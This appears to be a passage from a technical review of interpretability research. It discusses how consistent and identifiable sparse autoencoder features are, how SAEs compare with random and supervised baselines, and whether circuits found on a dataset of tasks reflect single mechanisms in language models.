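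### How far sparse autoencoders agree

Experiments can partly test whether real SAEs come close to these conditions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. An algorithm paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

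By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other SAE was unrelated to them. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another run would find.

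Agreement also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell when they used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common.

Differences between seeds do not by themselves prove that the problem has several best answers. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the many local optima of the training objective, where training can stop even if there is a single best answer. Agreement between seeds does not prove that an answer is correct either. PCA, for example, returns the same directions on every run because it requires them to be at right angles, even if the model's features are not.

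Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should check the codes as well as the dictionary. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. For example, two SAEs could contain the same three directions, yet one could reconstruct the activation (1, 1) above with two active latents and the other with one.

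They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct the data well, their latents occur in varied enough combinations, and a relaxed version of the restricted isometry property holds. The relaxed version covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data, so it can be measured.

Guided by this theory, they made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative coefficients, so that a direction and its opposite need only one latent. They added a penalty that pushes directions used together towards right angles. Finally, they replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. The table gives the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and the overlap between active latents (the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either):

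| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Each SAE has 40 active latents per input, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two standard SAEs agree on roughly 23 of them. The codes need a separate check because they can differ even when the dictionaries nearly match. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, with negative coefficients, the dictionaries were almost the same, but the active latents overlapped by only 0.49. When a slower standard algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91, so the simple encoder caused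 most of the disagreement.

On Pythia, however, the full set of changes reconstructed the activations best but gave slightly less agreement than the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Allowing negative coefficients helped most on this model.

Peng and colleagues interpret unstable SAEs more optimistically. They propose that the model has a fixed set of features, and that an SAE too small for all of them recovers the most common ones. SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, would then learn different dictionaries that share a core of features. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26%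 and 59% of their directions, while PCA shared at most 15%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions in this test, and a larger SAE has more candidates for a match. They also tested embeddings rather than the activations inside a model as it generates text.

Their theory leaves some freedom even when it applies. If "potatoes" is active only when "food" is, with strengths z_p and z_f and directions a_p and a_f, then for any positive λ

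z_f a_f + z_p a_p = (z_f + λz_p)a_f + z_p(a_p − λa_f)

Both sides use two latents, with positive coefficients, on the same inputs. The data can therefore determine when the "potatoes" latent should be active without determining its direction. Steering with that direction could give different results for two equally good dictionaries.

### Pairs in which unknown concepts change

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach between recording activations passively and writing minimal pairs. It uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in colour, texture and the opening adjective, but not in shape or object. Such pairs are easy to collect from sources such as Wikipedia.

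A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the two activations in each pair, rather than from the activations themselves. It is trained to reconstruct each difference from as few changes as possible. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out, so the method needs directions only for the concepts that change. It is reasonable to assume that these are no more numerous than the dimensions, even if the model represents far more concepts in total.

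For example, if only colour, texture and adjective vary, and each pair changes exactly two of them, every difference lies in one of three planes. The colour–texture and colour–adjective planes meet in a line, which is the direction for colour, so the pairs identify this direction even though colour never changes alone. If colour and texture always changed together, the pairs could not separate their two directions, and the rotation problem would return.

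Joshi and colleagues prove this in two stages. They first assume that the model represents concepts linearly, that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, and that the observed changes span the whole space of those concepts. Good reconstruction then recovers the changes up to an invertible linear mixture. To undo the mixture, they add the sparsity requirement and assume that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed together include changes to all the others, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Each learned direction then corresponds to one concept, up to order and scale.

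The guarantee depends on setting the sparsity limit to the true average number of changed concepts, which nobody knows for real text. The researchers also replace the count of changes with the sum of their sizes, because a count is hard to optimise. The method does not label the directions it finds, so someone still has to look at the pairs and work out what each direction stands for, such as colour.

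The choice of pairs provides some of the information that labels provide in a supervised method. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat this as an example of a general rule that what researchers can identify depends on the variation and interventions available to them. They compare it to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them.

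They conclude that interpretability claims need explicit causal assumptions. Researchers should state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the alternatives they cannot rule out with their evidence. For example, if replacing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, those activations affect refusal on the tested prompts, but the model may also have other mechanisms for refusal. An SAE with low reconstruction error shows that one sparse description exists, but not that the model has those features and no others.

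In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This share depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Starting from a task does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true.

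The researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 readings fit each circuit's activations. The count of circuits was not limited to the smallest ones, so some of the 85 may differ only in parts that don't affect the answer, but this does not explain why a single circuit has multiple readings.

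They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could store each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logical operations, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

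These are toy networks, and nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model. But XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so they had already tried every minimal pair. To reduce the number of explanations, they would have needed stricter tests of the network's internals, not more control over the input.

### What a controlled variable settles

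Controlling one variable usually narrows the choice of factorisation only slightly. Suppose we factorise the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small into 768 independent Gaussian sources of equal variance, with directions at right angles. Any rotation of these directions fits equally well, and specifying a rotation in 768 dimensions takes 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 numbers. Fixing one direction with a perfect minimal pair removes 767 of these numbers, or about 0.3%. The other 767 directions can still rotate freely among themselves.

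This may be enough, though, for a question about that one variable. Someone who wants to change the repeated name does not have to know how the model represents base64. But the controlled pair does not determine which components compute the variable or which algorithm uses it, as the XOR networks show.

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a practical way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model really uses. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. If an explanation predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it, it may not matter that another exists. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can always decide between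 explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject one because it needs one more neuron than an entirely different one.

Joshi and colleagues reply that passing a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in other situations. Two circuits can give the same output on every tested prompt but different outputs on the next one. Joshi and colleagues accept, however, that how much uniqueness is needed depends on the purpose. A classifier works equally well after any invertible linear mixing of its inputs. Steering may need only the right subspace, whereas editing a single fact requires the individual direction.

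It may also be possible to compare explanations without settling on one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test of whether two models solve a task in the same way, without first specifying how they solve it. The test makes variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then compares the internal representations. If a model is no closer to its own variants than to the other model, the pair scores high. On the indirect object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The test still relies on those earlier circuits to identify which components can safely be changed, so a mistaken or non-unique circuit could affect the result.

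## Whether factors found without a task are the ones the model uses

A factorisation could be the only one that meets its requirements and still consist of parts the model doesn't use. A layer's activations can include information that no later layer uses, so a latent can help reconstruct the activations, and match a concept people recognise, without affecting any output.

Testing whether a language model uses the factors found without a task is hard because nobody knows the model's true features. Some researchers have therefore started with systems whose workings they already know.

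### A microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, and a simulation gave the researchers the state of all its 3,510 transistors at every moment. They tried both a task-based method and a factorisation.

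Their tasks were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, though someone who knew nothing about computers might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

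These games are tasks, but they don't form minimal pairs. Any two differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which operation a transistor is used for. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

The researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activity of all the transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders, and compared the six resulting components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip uses these signals, but they explain very little about how it adds numbers or carries out instructions. A factor can therefore match something the system depends on and still leave most of the computation undescribed. The researchers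 note that they recorded only the start of each game, so the data covered little of what the chip can do.

They also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five they present had a direct role in setting that brightness. Researchers could similarly misjudge a latent's role if they label it only from the inputs that activate it.

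The study is a good reason for caution about such methods, but it can't show how often they mislead language model researchers. It analysed a chip that people designed rather than a trained network, and its six components give a much coarser description than an SAE does.

### Features planted in artificial data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. Matching these settings to the data made the problem easier than it is for a real model, where nobody knows the right settings.

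They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns a series of nested dictionaries.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

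The researchers then varied how often each feature appeared, from about once in 16 activations to once in 316,000, because real features seem to range from very common to very rare. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Missing rare features raises an SAE's reconstruction error only slightly. Here the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active. An SAE that learns only those features can use its remaining latents to approximate the rest, even if the directions of those latents match none of the planted features.

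Real features are often correlated, but the ones in this benchmark were independent. On another artificial benchmark that includes correlations, TopK again came closest to the true features. But this advantage did not carry over to a language model, where TopK SAEs with partly random components did almost as well as fully trained ones.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used these partly random SAEs as null models, deliberately meaningless comparisons that a real finding must beat. They made three kinds, each with one restricted component, and trained the rest as usual:

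- **Frozen decoder:** The directions in the dictionary stay random, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** A random encoder determines which inputs activate each latent most strongly. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

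They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini write a description of a latent and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. For the probing test, they selected the latent that best separated examples of a concept from other text, then measured how accurately that latent alone classified new examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

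The editing test uses facts such as "Paris is in France". The researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with 160 active latents:

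| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their comparison with scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one, but no single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every test. The frozen decoder was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was clearly worse at probing with five latents.

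The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it. The latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which still meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost at right angles to any given feature, so every latent has this freedom. The encoder can also learn exactly when the feature is present. It is therefore not surprising that these latents were easy to interpret.

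Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the highest possible similarity with such a feature to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These small drops support the researchers' view that the scores depend surprisingly little on learning the right directions.

The frozen encoder is a stricter test of interpretability because its latents have random activation patterns. About 30% of these latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so random patterns can look meaningful, but much less often than trained ones.

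The researchers repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds, on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each SAE, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs perform equally well.

Some of the close results on editing also have a simpler explanation, which is that even fully trained SAEs scored little better than an SAE that changed nothing. Such an SAE would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen fact and would always preserve the others. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at the later Gemma layer and in Llama, so a tie with random ones is not very informative in these cases.

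Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend comparing any new SAE design with all three baselines. This is useful because, as the probing results show, some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

### SAEs trained on random networks

One can also train the SAE normally and randomise the language model instead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and models with their original weights from before training. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it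 appeared, which removed any consistent connection between the text and the activations.

A language model described each latent and then judged whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated it. The trained and randomised versions of the largest Pythia model had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. Scores for the trained and randomised versions differed more in smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores differed between their trained one-layer model and a random one.

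A random network can produce latents that are easy to interpret because it still passes on information about its input. If "Monday" always has the same embedding, it can leave a recognisable pattern in the activations even after several random layers. An SAE could learn a latent for that pattern, and the label "the word Monday" would be accurate. But the latent would reflect the input text, not anything the model had learned to compute. Researchers can't check whether the model needs such a latent to predict text, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without it.

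Heap and colleagues did find a measure that differed between trained and random models. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and calculated the entropy of its activation across different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while latents in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

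Entropy rises across the layers of trained models, which suggests that SAEs find some structure that training creates, even though the usual interpretability score doesn't detect it. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the control with random embeddings also had high entropy.

### Matching latents to labelled concepts

Some metrics do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used images that people had already labelled, either with details of birds, such as a striped belly, or with the objects in a scene.

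For each labelled concept, the researchers looked for up to three latents that together were active on the right images. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of activating images that have the concept) and recall (the share of images with the concept that activate the latents):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. Allowing several latents keeps an SAE from failing just because it splits a concept between them.

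A good match could still come from something that often appears with the concept, such as a particular background. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs in which an object had disappeared from a scene. Their second score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents matched to the added concept are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed concept. Suppose that changing plain bellies to striped ones raises the share of pictures that activate the "striped" latents by 0.4 and lowers the share that activate the "plain" latents by 0.3. The score is then 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. (These numbers are invented.)

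Both of the researchers' scores fell clearly when they replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics were less reliable. One hardly changed, another separated the SAEs on only one of the two datasets, and the third gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

This doesn't contradict the results of Korznikov and colleagues, because the null models were different. An SAE with entirely random weights is much easier to beat than one trained normally except for a random component. The dictionaries were also much smaller, with at most 4,096 latents. Klotz and colleagues found that the matching score of untrained SAEs rose with dictionary size, because more latents give more chances of an accidental match. They subtracted this score when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

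As their dictionaries grew, TopK SAEs on the bird pictures generally matched the labels better, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A latent can therefore match a concept's label well across ordinary images without reliably responding when only that concept changes.

The edited images are minimal pairs, but the researchers changed only the input, so the scores don't show that the image model uses the matched latents to produce its output.

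### A standard based on a known circuit

To test whether latents affect a model's behaviour in the right way, researchers need a task whose variables they already understand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose the indirect object task in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had identified a circuit for it. They described each prompt by the name of the indirect object (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos).

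They then computed a supervised dictionary, in which every direction stands for one value of one variable. They assumed that the activation a on a prompt is approximately

a ≈ ā + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos

where ā is the average activation over all prompts. To find the direction for "Mary" as the indirect object, they averaged the activations on prompts with that indirect object and subtracted ā.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (1, 1) overall, (3, 1) when "Mary" is the indirect object, and (1, 2) when "John" is. Subtracting the overall average gives the direction (2, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". To change "Mary" to "John" in the activation (3.2, 1.5), we subtract (2, 0) and add (0, 1), which gives (1.2, 2.5) and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

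Simple averages work here because the three variables are independent in the dataset. If "Mary" usually came first, for example, its average would also include information about position. Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression in such cases.

They compared this dictionary with SAEs in three ways:

- **Approximation:** They replaced the activations of heads in the circuit with their reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error, to see whether the error still contained useful information.
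- **Control:** They removed and added a few latents to change one variable. An edit counted as correct if the model predicted the same next token as it did when the researchers patched in the real activation from a changed prompt.
- **Interpretability:** They used F1 to check whether each latent was active on prompts with a particular name, position or combination of these. They also tested whether removing the latents with clear interpretations harmed performance.

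The control test needs to limit both the size of the edit and the number of latents. If a dictionary had a separate latent for every combination of two names and a position, exchanging one latent for another would produce any desired change, even though the dictionary had not separated the variables.

With the supervised dictionary, exchanging a single direction gave the same prediction as real patching more than 80% of the time for every variable and place tested. The SAEs did worse. Editing latents in SAEs trained on prompts from the task could change the position and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it took changes to more latents. In SAEs trained on general web text, changes to 32 or more latents were often needed for a clear effect. The web-text SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on the task prompts with random, frozen directions.

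Many latents in the SAEs trained on general text matched names or positions well, and their interpretations fitted the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads. A lack of recognisable latents therefore does not explain this result. A dictionary can be useful for describing what a head does but poor for changing it.

### What newer SAE designs changed

These results came from the original SAE design, which the researchers had not tuned extensively. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published a revised version that added two newer designs, TopK SAEs and gated SAEs. On the control test, both were competitive with the supervised dictionary when the researchers removed one latent and added another. They did best when an algorithm chose the most useful latents for each edit, whatever those latents seemed to represent. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse.

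This is a substantial improvement, but for dictionaries built with a task in mind. The researchers trained the newer SAEs on prompts for the indirect object task and set the TopK SAEs to use three latents at a time, the same number as the supervised dictionary. These SAEs needed no labels, but their training data and settings reflected what the researchers already knew. SAEs of the older design trained on general text did even worse at control than those trained on the task.

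The supervised dictionary is an imperfect standard too, because other variables might describe the same computation equally well. A dictionary that found those variables could be scored unfairly, so Makelov and colleagues also allowed edits that ignored the interpretation of each latent.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also used the supervised dictionary to examine what the older SAEs had missed. The queries of one name mover head represent both the indirect object and the repeated name. Both matter, since ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found clear latents for many indirect objects but very few repeated names.

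The researchers call this feature occlusion. An SAE learns the variable with the larger magnitude and misses another that also affects the output, sometimes even when the difference in magnitude is small. To test whether magnitude was the cause, they used the supervised dictionary to shrink the part of the activations that represents the indirect object. The more they shrank it, the more latents the SAEs learned for repeated names. This is good evidence for their explanation because they changed the suspected cause directly.

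Feature over-splitting is a different problem, in which an SAE divides one simple variable among many latents. Position has only two values in this task, yet SAEs often used ten or more latents for it. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with the same position, and the groups had no clear meaning of their own.

Similar latents appeared across different random seeds and datasets more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the SAEs had not simply fitted random details of their training data. Makelov and colleagues also studied artificial data made of two equal clouds of points. An SAE with many randomly chosen latents could reach a lower training loss than one with a single latent for each cloud, however strong the sparsity penalty and however large the dataset. The training objective itself can therefore favour splitting.

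Over-splitting makes the dictionary harder to use, because someone who wants to change the position has to find and change the right latents for each prompt. It doesn't prove that the SAE misrepresents the model, because the model may not represent position as a single variable with two values.

### Larger tests with known concepts

A single task in GPT-2 small is a narrow basis for judging SAEs, but the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes other tasks and larger models. Shafran and colleagues report eight comparisons on its localisation test. The supervised method DAS beat SAEs in all eight, and SAEs beat PCA in only four.

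Two other studies use many more concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probing on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Korznikov and colleagues cite their results as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. *AxBench* (2025) tests steering and covers 500 concepts. Its subtitle includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

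Supervised methods have an advantage in such tests because they use labelled examples of the distinction being tested. An SAE that does worse than a supervised method may still have learned something useful, but a researcher who already has a concept in mind and enough labelled examples may have little reason to use it. Doing worse than PCA is stronger evidence against an SAE, since PCA doesn't use labels to find its directions either.

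### From average scores to single latents

A metric that can't distinguish real dictionaries from null models gives very little evidence about whether a dictionary is meaningful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that we think a dictionary has a 50% chance of being meaningful. If 95% of meaningful dictionaries and 90% of meaningless ones pass a test, passing raises that chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If only 5% of meaningless dictionaries passed, passing would raise it to 95%. The first test's weakness isn't evidence that the dictionary is meaningless.

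An SAE's average interpretability score is weak evidence about whether the model uses a particular latent. Korznikov and colleagues calculated each SAE's score from 200 randomly chosen latents. Two SAEs could have the same average even if one contained several latents that the model relies on and the other contained none. Researchers can test an individual latent by ablating it or changing its value. Makelov and colleagues found that removing the latents with clear interpretations often greatly reduced GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect object task, even though the same SAEs worked poorly for precise edits.

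A benchmark of known concepts can show which of those concepts an SAE missed, but not whether the SAE's unmatched latents are useful. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that are important to the model but missing from the labels.

Such a benchmark could even penalise a discovery. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for ordinary text encoded in base64. If the benchmark's only relevant label were "base64", this latent would have low recall because it does not activate on any other base64 strings, and its F1 score would therefore be lower than that of a less specific latent.

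## Whether a circuit found on one task describes the model or the dataset

When researchers refer to "the circuit" for indirect object identification, they assume that GPT-2 small processes every such sentence in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure has no step that tests this assumption. The procedure scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores over the dataset, and returns one circuit made of the highest-scoring edges.

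Averaging edge scores over a dataset can hide differences between prompts. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts use one route through the model and the other 10 use a different route. If each edge on these routes scores 1 on the prompts that use it and 0 on the rest, edges on the first route average 0.9 and edges on the second average 0.1. An edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt then ranks above the whole second route. A small circuit will therefore leave out the second route, and a larger one will include both routes without indicating that no prompt uses both.

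### Two tasks in one circuit

To see what happens when a dataset contains different mechanisms, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model has to remember what belongs with what. A prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then break off just before naming what box D contains. They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit containing the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

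| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit is almost useless on the other's task (a negative score is worse than ablating everything). But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, so its faithfulness alone gives no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

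Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one keeps only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it performs no worse on addition. The top 5% evidently included many edges that addition did not need, which left room for a second mechanism.

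With EAP-IG, the same pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. The tasks don't have to be evenly balanced. In GPT-2 small, the researchers mixed indirect object prompts with a task of copying a repeated sequence. Once the indirect object prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found on those prompts alone.

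With the cruder EAP method, though, two of nine combinations did not show this mixing. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured addition. In the other exception, the separate circuits already worked fairly well on each other's task.

These results are a problem for explaining a whole model by gradually widening the dataset. The circuit could stay highly faithful while including more and more unrelated mechanisms. Eventually it would be the entire model, which reproduces its own behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it.

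### Variants of the same task

Researchers don't normally mix addition with entity binding, so Rai and colleagues next asked whether a single task can contain several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In the indirect object task, for example, they added a third person, put the sentence in the passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding, they listed eight objects and varied which one the question was about.

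They compared two variants, i and j, only if the variants differed in one of these respects. For each pair they found a separate circuit for each variant and calculated how much worse i's circuit was on j's prompts than j's own circuit:

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the prompts' own circuit by more than would be expected from the choice of test prompts alone. In Llama, for example, the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.91 on its own prompts, while the circuit for the first object scored 0.52 on the same prompts. This shortfall of 0.39 was well above the 0.12 allowed for the choice of prompts. The reverse transfer also failed, with a shortfall of 0.18.

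The results for all 136 pairs, counting each model separately, were as follows:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so this fraction reflects that task more than tasks in general. All nine pairs for sequence copying transfer both ways, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit much.

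The seven pairs that failed both ways are the paper's strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. The change from names to letters failed both ways in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. Other failures were much milder. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the dedicated circuit. This counts as a failure because the shortfall slightly exceeds the allowance, but the circuit retains 92% of the behaviour and so captures nearly all of the mechanism.

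The allowance also covers only the choice of test prompts, not the considerable variation that would come from searching for the same circuit again with different prompts. When the researchers split one variant's prompts in half and found a circuit for each half, the number of edges in both circuits was only 58% of the number in either. The figure was 54% for variants that transferred both ways, 55% for those that transferred one way and 45% for those that transferred neither way. Edge overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer.

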